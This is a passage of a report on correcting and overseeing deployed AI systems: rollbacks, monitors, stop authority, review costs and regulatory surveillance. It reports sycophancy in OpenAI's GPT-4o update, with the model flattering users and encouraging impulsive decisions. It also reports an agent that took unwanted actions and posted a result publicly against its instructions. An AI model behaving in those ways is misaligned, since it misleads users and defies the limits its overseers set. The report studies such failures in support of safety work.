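The correction should depend on the cause of the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that current responses are mainly guardrails (such as filters) and automated retraining. It calls for a catalogue that matches causes to corrections. Retraining would not have fixed Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, and retraining the hospital software on more recent bills would have preserved its bias.

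### An early framework and its successors

In 2023 there was little public work on what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a framework based largely on incident response in cybersecurity. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, such as help with designing a pathogen.

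Their toolbox includes most of the corrections in the table and adds two for deliberate misuse: blocking particular users and limiting how often people can use a model. Neither would help much with the benefits assistant, since the man did nothing wrong.

Their distinction between *containment*, which stops a problem from spreading, and *remediation*, which removes its cause, is more useful for the agency. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, closing the account may contain the problem. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed in that case, but the developer can still restrict the model to a few approved customers while it works on a remedy.

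One of their invented cases shows how selective a correction can be. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents built on its model practical for the first time. Someone then uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after finding the culprits and adding further restrictions.

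Some corrections have to be automatic because people would be too slow. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But an automatic shutdown can go off needlessly, so they suggest a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering, and a high threshold for drastic ones.

Later work has mostly extended this framework, and there is little sign that anyone has tested it as a whole. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes it in a broader system of defences. The industry has also produced its own guide for security teams, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

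Practice seems to have moved more slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for its incident procedures at the time, because the company had promised in its policy to develop them but had said little about what they would contain. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented ways to slow, suspend, retire or terminate a model service and found that four vendors offered them only in part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists incident playbooks as something organisations could develop. Real incidents are better evidence of how corrections work under pressure.

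### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Within days OpenAI published two accounts of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

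The problem began in training, where OpenAI normally tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This time the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

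The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests of capability and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of people the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

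The company had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test results, and it chose to release. It later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable |
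| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings teaches it to flatter people, their ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem. An independent measure, such as whether the model agreed with false statements, would have been more likely to reveal it.

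After the update went live, user feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse it. Reports from people are common in other services too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

OpenAI started with the lighter correction, new instructions, which reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the heavier one, a rollback. They began the rollback the next day and carried it out gradually to keep the service stable. A product with 500 million weekly users had still run the faulty version for several days. OpenAI could roll back only because it still had a version it considered acceptable.

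In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised changes to training, instructions and testing. In its second, OpenAI also admitted that it had overruled testers' misgivings, and it changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

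The rule on blocking addresses the central problem in this failure, but it is hard to apply because testers will sometimes have misgivings about a good model. OpenAI doesn't report how often that had happened before. A record comparing testers' past misgivings with what users later experienced would help OpenAI judge how much weight to give new ones.

Later evidence suggests that sycophancy fell but did not go away. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test covered the kind of failure that engineers had just spent months trying to reduce. Sycophancy was still common elsewhere in the industry. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about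 50 percent more often than people did. Flattery was still behind most of the reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations from December 2025.

### OpenAI's internal pause in 2026

OpenAI could act more freely a year later, when a problem appeared in a model that only a limited group inside the company was using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model was designed to work alone for very long periods. While monitoring its use, the company saw the model take unwanted actions that the pre-release tests had not covered, and paused access.

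It then turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Engineers trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the work as a whole instead of judging each action separately. If the work seems likely to exceed a limit the user set, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users could also see better what the model was doing.

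Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI has since adjusted the system to interrupt people less often, because the first version was deliberately cautious.

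OpenAI gives no figures for the replays, and a few weeks is a short time to look for a rare failure. But it made its decisions in a sensible order. It stopped the system before it had a remedy, tested the remedy on known failures, and then restored only some of the access. Pausing a model with a few internal users is far less disruptive than withdrawing one that millions of people rely on.

### Checking that a correction worked

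Engineers can often check an ordinary software fix by repeating the input that caused the fault. Microsoft warns that this doesn't work for AI, because a model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt today may give a different reply to the same prompt tomorrow.

Suppose the benefits assistant ignores the man's pay cut in 30 percent of replays. If engineers change its instructions and then get five good replies in a row, the chance of that happening when the change did nothing is

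0.7⁵ = 0.17

Suppose testers replay a conversation on a corrected system that still fails 30 percent of the time. They would need nine replies to bring the chance that all of them are good below 5 percent, so nine good replies would show only that the failure rate was probably below 30 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 1 percent, they would need about 300 good replies in a row, by the rule of three. They should also replay the conversation on the uncorrected version first, because without its failure rate they can't tell how much a run of good replies means.

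Engineers who have studied the man's conversation may also fix the system's behavior in that conversation and little else. The agency could withhold half of the known failures from them until the final test. Its advisers could write new versions of the rest, such as one about a woman who has lost her second job and wants to move in with her parents.

The agency also has to look for failures that the correction causes. Developers of chat assistants worry that a model trained to avoid dangerous requests will also refuse harmless ones. The 2023 test XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

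For the benefits assistant, the equivalent is a needless question about money. Each day 400 people ask about ending a claim, and 50 of them need that question. Telling the assistant to ask everyone would reach all 50 but bother the other 350. Telling it to ask only people who mention money might reach 45 of the 50 and bother 40 others. If the agency tested only the failed conversations, asking everyone would look like the better correction. But the official responsible for benefits policy might well prefer to miss five people and spare 310 others, particularly if advisers could catch some of the five later.

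Whoever grades these tests may be too generous. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulates this problem with sets of ten proposed updates. When the evaluator's optimism was set at 0.25, the highest level tried, a naive rule for adopting updates let through a harmful one in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and larger samples didn't help. The paper's stricter rule let none through. But with samples of 5,000, its power to adopt real improvements was only 53 to 76 percent, depending on the evaluator's optimism. Some of the updates that a strict rule rejects may therefore be corrections that people need.

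If the new version passes, the agency can try it on live conversations without giving it to everyone. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes two methods. In a *shadow deployment*, the new version receives copies of real requests, but people see only the old version's replies. This is safe, but it can't show how people would respond to a new question about their income. In a *canary deployment*, a small share of people get the new version, and engineers expand or reverse the release depending on the measurements.

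If the agency gives the new version 5 percent of its conversations for a week, that version will handle 35,000. About 140 of these will be about ending a claim, and 17 or 18 will resemble the man's. Reviewers could read all 140 and would soon notice if the assistant were still ignoring pay cuts. But if the correction had also introduced a serious fault that affects one conversation in 100,000, there would be only a 30 percent chance of it appearing at all that week.

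The agency therefore has to keep measuring after the full release. It could restart its CUSUM chart for ignored facts, using the new, lower failure rate as the baseline, since the old baseline would hide a partial return of the fault. It should also record which signal led to each correction and what happened next. Once a response has worked several times with human approval, the agency could automate it, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends.

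### Approving corrections in advance

In some fields a developer also needs a regulator's permission to change a system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device, and a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before changing such software significantly. This protects patients from careless updates but can delay corrections.

A manufacturer can ask for permission earlier by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress made this law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

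The plan for a hypothetical product that flags possible strokes on brain scans would describe the changes, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners. It would also include a protocol specifying which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and how it will release the update. The protocol might require the new version to catch at least 90 percent of strokes in a fresh set of scans, with no age group below 87 percent. If the version fell short, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. An impact assessment would set out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, since changes that look beneficial separately can cause problems when combined, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o.

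A plan covers only foreseen changes within the device's intended use. If the stroke software started missing a type of stroke for an unforeseen reason, the manufacturer might still need a new submission to fix it. It is also easier to set a pass mark for detecting strokes than for good sense. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most advanced models should repeat a full risk assessment before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A large correction could presumably count as such an update.

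The invented agency could use the same idea without a regulator. Its policy official could authorise engineers in advance to roll back the model, add a warning about a deadline, or send a type of question to advisers, provided the new version passed the tests for needless questions. A change to the kinds of support the assistant mentions would still need the official's approval, because it affects policy.

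### What a correction cannot reach

Correcting the assistant protects later users but doesn't help people who have already acted on its bad advice. If the fault lasted 30 days before the agency noticed it, about 1,500 people would have had conversations like the man's. If one in five followed the advice, 300 would have closed a claim they might have needed. The agency could find them in its claims records, phone them and reopen their claims. To do this, it would have to keep its logs long enough and be able to match conversations to claims, which claimants might reasonably object to.

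OpenAI had no such list after the GPT-4o update. It could restore the old model, but it couldn't know who had quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative after a flattering conversation. Kashmir Hill's article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the case. The internal pause in 2026 also came too late for one of the agent's actions. The agent had posted a result publicly against its instructions, and OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method.

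Developers also lose control of copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions they describe are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the model. The same applies to a stolen model. A developer can publish a corrected version and explain the fault, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Large deployments usually run on rented computers, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help identify and shut down harmful ones. That would do little about a copy on somebody's own machine.

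Some people depend on the version that the developer wants to remove. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to rely on it. A company that withdraws an established model may break its customers' software and lose those customers to a less careful competitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

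The dependence can be personal as well as technical. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After many people complained, some because they missed its warmth, the company restored it for paying customers within days. Users may resist a change that a developer considers an improvement.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow a developer to restrict a model in an emergency. They also recommend fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, for customers whose work is safety-critical. According to Shen and colleagues, Canada's rules for automated decisions in government call for contingency plans or backup systems in case a system becomes unavailable.

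The invented agency's advisers are the obvious backup, but they couldn't take over all 100,000 conversations. If each can handle 40 calls a day, that would take 2,500 advisers. The 400 people who want to end a claim would need only ten. The agency could therefore decide in advance which callers get an adviser when the assistant is off, and give everyone else the published rules and a date by which to expect an answer.

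## Organising the work inside a company or public body

Someone at the invented agency has to decide when to switch the assistant off, and the reviewers' findings have to reach that person in time. Otherwise, a reviewer could spot the mistake in the man's conversation and wait three weeks for the committee that can act on it to meet. By then about 1,050 more people would have had conversations like his.

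### Roles and the authority to stop

The *owner* is the manager who is responsible for the assistant, decides what it is for and pays for corrections. *Reviewers* grade conversations. *Domain experts*, here the experienced benefits advisers, help write the rubric, settle disputed grades and phone people who got bad advice. An *incident lead* takes charge when something goes wrong, keeps the record and chases anyone who misses a deadline. In a small organisation one person may do several of these jobs.

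Someone other than the owner should have the authority to stop the assistant, and that person shouldn't be responsible for its sales or use. A manager whose targets depend on how many calls the assistant takes off the phone lines will tend to want another week of data before stopping it, and may sincerely believe the data are needed. At the invented agency, the authority could go to the director who handles claimants' complaints and reports directly to the agency's head.

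That director could also be biased. If her superiors blamed her for every failure but never for a needless stop, she would stop the assistant too readily. The agency could therefore have her report the harm from each stop as well, such as missed deadlines. It could also let her stop the assistant without the owner's agreement but require that agreement to restart it.

Finding a fault achieves little if nobody who knows about it can act. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The judge model that checked the food-ordering agent had no power to fail a conversation, and OpenAI released its GPT-4o update although some testers had misgivings.

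Many organisations may be unprepared to halt an AI system. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 professionals in such fields. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Fifty-six percent didn't know how long it would take to halt a system in a security incident. Someone else in their organisations may know, but these are the people one would expect to ask.

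### What organisations do now

The best data come from American hospitals, because the US government funds a regular survey of their technology. In 2023, 61 percent of hospitals that used predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. By 2024, 71 percent had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57 percent had done so for bias, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* from ONC, the government's health technology office.

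In the survey, 79 percent of hospitals said they monitor models after putting them into use, but that figure includes hospitals that monitor only a few of their models. The share that monitor all or most of them is 58 percent, which *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also reports. Another 18 percent answered "don't know", although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. All these figures are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after checking a model once.

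Independent hospitals are much less likely to check their models than hospitals that belong to a group. In 2024, 41 percent of them tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 76 percent of hospitals in a group, and 38 percent monitored them in use, compared with 62 percent. Size made less difference. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 53 percent monitored their models, compared with 65 percent of those with more than 400. A small hospital in a group can presumably use the group's specialists, though the survey doesn't test that explanation.

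Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36 percent of hospitals with predictive AI in 2023 to 61 percent in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and 32 percent had a chatbot for patients. The study covered adoption, so it remains unclear how many hospitals test those chatbots.

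Organisations often divide responsibility among several people. About three-quarters of the hospitals told ONC that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee (66 percent) and heads of department (60 percent). In British finance, Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84 percent of firms had a person accountable for their approach to AI, but most had three or more accountable people or bodies. Sharing responsibility can help, as long as everyone knows who can stop the system, including outside working hours. The hospital survey asked who evaluates models, and that may not be the person who can stop them.

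Evidence from other sectors is weaker. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) drew 351 participants through newsletters, industry partners and advertising. Of those whose organisations had an active interest in generative AI, 48 percent said they monitored AI systems in production, and 54 percent had a plan for responding to incidents. But only 30 percent of organisations had put generative AI into production, so some of the rest may have had little to monitor. The survey's figures for small companies are unusable because it reports the share that monitor systems as 9 percent in one place and 29 percent in another.

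In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 36 percent of respondents said people approved most AI actions beforehand, while 20 percent didn't know how anyone oversaw AI decisions at their organisation. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only about 30 percent of organisations reached the third of four levels of maturity in strategy, governance and controls on agents. These results are still better than those of a few years ago. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that in 2022, 76 percent of large companies had made ethical commitments about AI, hired staff for it or spoken publicly about it, but 2 percent kept a log of incidents.

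### Why monitoring falls short

Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues why monitoring AI systems after release is difficult. They lacked trusted guidelines on what to measure, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to check the results or an agent works on one task for hours. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and an organisation without them may be confident only because it doesn't know what it is failing to measure.

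Competition makes this worse because developers want to release quickly and have little reason to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for. Paperwork can also cause delays. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a study that was exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

Rao and colleagues collected these complaints but did not measure how common each one is. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45 percent of respondents blamed pressure to reach the market quickly, 34 percent a lack of budget and 33 percent a lack of knowledge. Among technical leaders, who have to meet the release dates, 56 percent blamed the pressure to move quickly.

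Participants were also unsure what their organisations planned to do after finding an anomaly. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because the agency can quickly decide who should contact whom, whereas it can't create a supply of AI specialists.

### A plan for the invented assistant

The plan starts with an entry in an inventory, since nobody can oversee a system they don't know about. The US government requires its agencies to keep one. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf software together once a year, but they must list every "high-impact" use separately. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including a voice assistant for its call centres. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal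 government* found that the number of agencies reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

An inventory doesn't ensure that anyone does the work. The deadline for high-impact uses to meet minimum risk-management standards was April 2026, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that several Justice Department bodies had not completed the required assessments. The invented agency's entry therefore needs names and dates.

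| Part of the plan | What the invented agency writes |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Benefits-advice assistant, high impact, 100,000 conversations a day; names of the owner, supplier and model version |
| Intended use | Explain published benefit rules and point out support that people may have missed |
| Limits | Never decides a claim; sends questions about eviction notices and appeals to an adviser |
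| Samples and rubric | 1,000 random conversations and the judge's flags each day, graded on the four-item rubric; a few dozen calls a month to people who closed a claim |
| Review frequency | Test questions and failure counts daily, disputed grades weekly, the judge's error rates quarterly and after every update |
| Thresholds | CUSUM above 20; any new error about a deadline or repayment; one confirmed loss of a home |
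| Appeals | Anyone can ask an adviser to check a reply |
| Authority to stop | The director of complaints, with a deputy for nights and weekends |
| Approval lapses | After 12 months, or 30 days after a change of underlying model |

The agency should settle the intended use and the measures of success before it sees results. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for health systems, preferably in public, so that developers can't later switch to a more convenient outcome. If the agency has promised to track how many people lose support after following the assistant's advice, it can't easily replace that figure with a count of thumbs-up ratings.

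*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes putting thresholds into the release software, which would automatically advance a version or roll it back and keep a record for auditors. The design and a plan for testing it have been published, but no results yet. The idea suits the agency's test questions about deadlines, which have right answers, but a person still needs to judge whether the assistant asks people too much about their money.

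When a measure crosses its threshold, such as the limit on the chart of ignored facts, the *escalation path* sets out who must act and by when.

1. **By 10 a.m.** the incident lead opens a record and checks for a false alarm, such as an update to the judge.
2. **By 1 p.m.** the incident lead starts the precaution the agency has approved in advance and sends people who want to end a claim to an adviser.
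3. **By Tuesday evening** the owner names a likely cause and proposes a correction, with the supplier's help if the fault lies in the model.
4. **By Thursday evening** the director decides in writing whether to keep the restriction, roll the assistant back or suspend it.

If the owner misses the Tuesday deadline, the case goes to the director anyway and the precaution stays in place. Without this rule, a busy or reluctant owner could keep a faulty assistant running just by not answering. A single bad conversation follows a shorter path, in which an adviser phones the person by noon the next day. In the man's case, that would have been before the agency closed his claim. The agency should rehearse and time both paths twice a year, and the rehearsals should include actually switching the assistant off at a quiet hour.

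The expiry date takes the assistant out of use unless its owner makes the case for keeping it, using the year's failures, corrections and outcome calls. Most software stays in use until someone argues for removing it, which helps explain why many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Renewal can become a formality, so the director should have to answer a specific question, such as whether she would approve the assistant today if it were new.

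A late renewal form shouldn't leave 100,000 people without advice. The owner could start the renewal two months early. If it still wasn't complete by the deadline, the assistant could answer only general questions and pass individual cases to advisers as far as staffing allowed.

### What the review costs

The judge model in the invented case flags 1,089 conversations a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 54 hours. A reviewer can perhaps manage six and a half hours of careful reading in a working day, so the agency needs eight or nine reviewers working every day. Because the assistant also runs at weekends and reviewers take holidays, the agency has to employ about 14 if each works 220 days a year.

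Those reviewers would find up to 90 serious failures a day, and advisers would have to phone the people affected. If each adviser made 40 calls a day, this would require about four more employees. At $60,000 a year each, all 18 employees would cost $1.08 million a year, or about $33 for every failure found. Suppose one in five of the people affected would otherwise lose $1,500 in support, an average of $300 each. The work would then pay for itself if one call in nine came in time to prevent any loss.

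A second model could reduce the reviewers' reading by checking the flagged conversations more closely, for example by comparing the person's circumstances with the rules. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the real failures and rejects 80 percent of the false alarms. Of the judge's 90 correct flags, 81 would remain, along with 200 of its 999 false alarms. Reviewers would then have 281 conversations to read, which would take 14 hours.

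The filter would throw out nine serious failures a day, on top of the ten the judge had already missed. The agency also needs 1,000 random conversations a day for its drift chart, and it should read about 50 of the filter's rejections to find out what is being lost.

| What people read each day | Conversations | Hours | Reviewers at work | Serious failures found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
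| All flags | 1,089 | 54 | 8 or 9 | 90 |
| Flags that pass the second filter | 281 | 14 | 2 or 3 | 81 |
| All flags and a random 1,000 | 2,089 | 104 | 16 | 90 |
| Filtered flags, 50 rejections and a random 1,000 | 1,331 | 67 | 10 | 82 |

The filter saves about 40 hours a day, the work of ten employees, or roughly $620,000 a year. It also misses about 3,300 serious failures a year, so the agency saves about $190 for each one missed. The filter is not worth using if a phone call would have prevented an average loss of $300, but it is if the agency can easily repay people, so that they lose only time worth an average of $30. The agency could also use the filter for most topics and have people read every flag about housing.

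These rates are guesses, and a real filter could do worse. Models tend to share mistakes, so a filter similar to the judge might repeat many of its false alarms. If it rejected only 40 percent of them, reviewers would still have 680 conversations to read. It might also be most likely to reject conversations with omissions like the one in the man's, because every sentence of that reply was correct. The agency should measure the filter on flagged conversations, which are harder than average. Reading 50 rejections a day would turn up about four missed failures a week, enough to show within a month or two which kinds the filter tends to miss.

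### Central teams, product teams and purchased services

A *central team* oversees every AI system in the organisation. It can afford a statistician, use the same definitions everywhere and notice when two systems fail in the same way. Its members don't report to any system's owner, which makes it easier for them to deliver bad news. But they know less about benefit rules than the advisers do, and a team with 30 systems to watch may take weeks to reach the one that is failing.

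If the assistant's own team does the work, reviewers can ask an adviser across the room about a doubtful case, and engineers can start a correction the same day. The weakness is that everyone works for the assistant's owner. Separate teams may also grade the same kind of failure differently, so the agency's head can't compare their reports.

A purchased service suits an organisation that can't hire specialists. It can supply the logging software, a judge model and people who have set up such systems before. The vendor doesn't know the agency's claimants, needs access to their conversations, and wants the agency to renew its contract. It also can't stop the assistant unless the agency gives it that power.

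Banks commonly combine the first two approaches in what they call three lines of defence. Front-line staff manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk team checks them, and internal auditors check both. ONC compares this arrangement to the way hospitals share responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, describes one in which a health system's own governance team and third-party reviewers both evaluate its AI.

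The invented agency could place its reviewers and advisers with the assistant's team, since most of their work requires knowing the rules. A central team could set the thresholds, regrade 50 of their conversations a week and report to the director of complaints. The agency could buy the software. Nobody seems to have measured which arrangement catches the most failures, so this choice is based on incentives and on who has the relevant knowledge. The gap between independent hospitals and those in groups suggests that shared specialists may help.

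### What a small deployer can do

Suppose a town council runs a similar assistant that handles 200 conversations a day, and one employee can spare two hours a week to check it. She can read 40 conversations in that time, or 520 in three months. If she finds no serious failures, she can conclude from the rule of three only that they affect fewer than about 0.6 percent of conversations, which could still mean one a day.

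She can't measure rare failures, but she can reduce the harm they do. The council could limit the assistant to questions where a mistake is easy to repair and put a phone number in every reply that mentions a deadline. She could read every complaint and ask the assistant the same 30 questions after each update. The council should also name someone who can switch the assistant off, and have that person try doing so. None of this needs a long policy, and a single page with names and phone numbers would be enough. Dotan and colleagues heard from a start-up that worried its lack of written policies would hide the work it was doing, and they argue that small firms often develop good habits before they write them down.

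For everything else the council depends on its supplier, as many larger organisations do. Richwine and colleagues found that 83 percent of hospitals with a chatbot for patients got it entirely from a source other than their records-system supplier. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside companies supplied a third of financial firms' AI uses. In the same survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* describes this problem as particularly acute when the AI came from outside the firm. NIST's workshop participants also struggled to keep up with suppliers that added AI features to products already in use.

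The council's contract should therefore require the supplier to:

- give 30 days' notice before changing the model or adding a feature, and let the council keep the old version while it runs its test questions;
- record the model version with every conversation, and let the council export its logs;
- share test results for the kinds of question the council's residents ask, including how often any built-in filter misses failures or raises false alarms;
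- report a serious fault within two days of learning of it, even if another customer found it;
- answer the council's own reports of serious faults by a fixed deadline;
- provide an off switch that the council can use itself, with no charge for using it;
- use residents' conversations only for purposes the council has agreed to;
- allow an outside expert to test the assistant.

The notice period needs an exception for urgent repairs, or the supplier would have to leave a dangerous fault in place for a month. By law, the council may remain responsible for some duties even if the contract assigns them to the supplier.

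A council with 200 conversations a day has little bargaining power, and a large supplier may offer only its standard terms. Twenty councils that buy together would have more, and they could share a rubric, a set of test questions and one part-time specialist. If no supplier will promise notice of changes, the council can still use an assistant for questions such as when the office opens, where a wrong answer means a wasted trip for someone.

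## Outside checks by regulators, auditors and the public

The director of complaints can stop the hypothetical assistant, but she works for the agency. The agency and its supplier hold nearly all the evidence of the assistant's mistakes, and the burden of acting on it also falls on them. If they stopped counting how many people close claims they need, few outsiders would notice.

Outsiders have sometimes found what the makers of a system missed or had no reason to look for. University researchers measured the racial bias in the hospital software, and others showed how many sepsis patients Epic's model missed. Both teams had medical records from a hospital that used the product. Most outsiders have no comparable data, so they depend on laws or agreements that make companies share evidence.

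### Drug and device surveillance

Medicine has been working on this problem since the early 1960s, when doctors found that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Governments then set up systems to collect reports of suspected side effects. In the United States, a drug's manufacturer must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. Device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries from devices, so the evidence doesn't all come from the company selling the product.

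A pile of reports doesn't show how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Regulators therefore compare the reports with each other, for example with the *proportional reporting ratio*:

PRR = (share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose the regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. Of 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 mention it. The ratio is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. A common rule is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests the difference isn't just chance. A high ratio doesn't prove the drug is at fault, since doctors may be giving it to people whose livers were already failing.

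An ombudsman who received complaints about many public chatbots could use the same method. If 12 percent of complaints about one benefits assistant involved a claim closed by mistake, compared with 2 percent of complaints about the other chatbots, the ombudsman would have a reason to investigate, even without knowing how many conversations each had handled.

The method has two large weaknesses. First, most people don't report. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported. Second, reports don't reliably reveal an increase in something that was already common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so few doctors would think to report one as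 a side effect. The FDA has since built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and health records for such increases. The man's loss is more like a Vioxx heart attack than a thalidomide birth defect, because plenty of people close housing claims for good reasons.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a drug, an AI assistant can change overnight, so a complaint that doesn't record the model version may describe a system that no longer exists. Drugs also have to pass clinical trials before sale, so surveillance adds to what regulators already know about their effects on patients. Most chatbots need no such approval, so evidence about their effects on users mostly accumulates after release. AI medical devices do need approval, and the change control plans described earlier are part of that system.

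A doctor usually oversees a patient's use of a drug and can recognise reactions that the patient can't. Nobody has that role when a person asks a chatbot about rent. Drugs also have a limited set of approved uses, whereas people use the same language model for help with homework, contracts and grief, and what counts as a harmful reply differs in each.

AI should be easier to check than drugs in one respect, because a developer can replay a conversation, which a drug company can't do with a patient's illness, and can count from its logs exactly how many people used the faulty version. A regulator with a right to those logs could know far more about an AI system than about a drug.

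### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act comes closest to medical surveillance. Under the Act, a *provider* is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which either form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve listed purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits.

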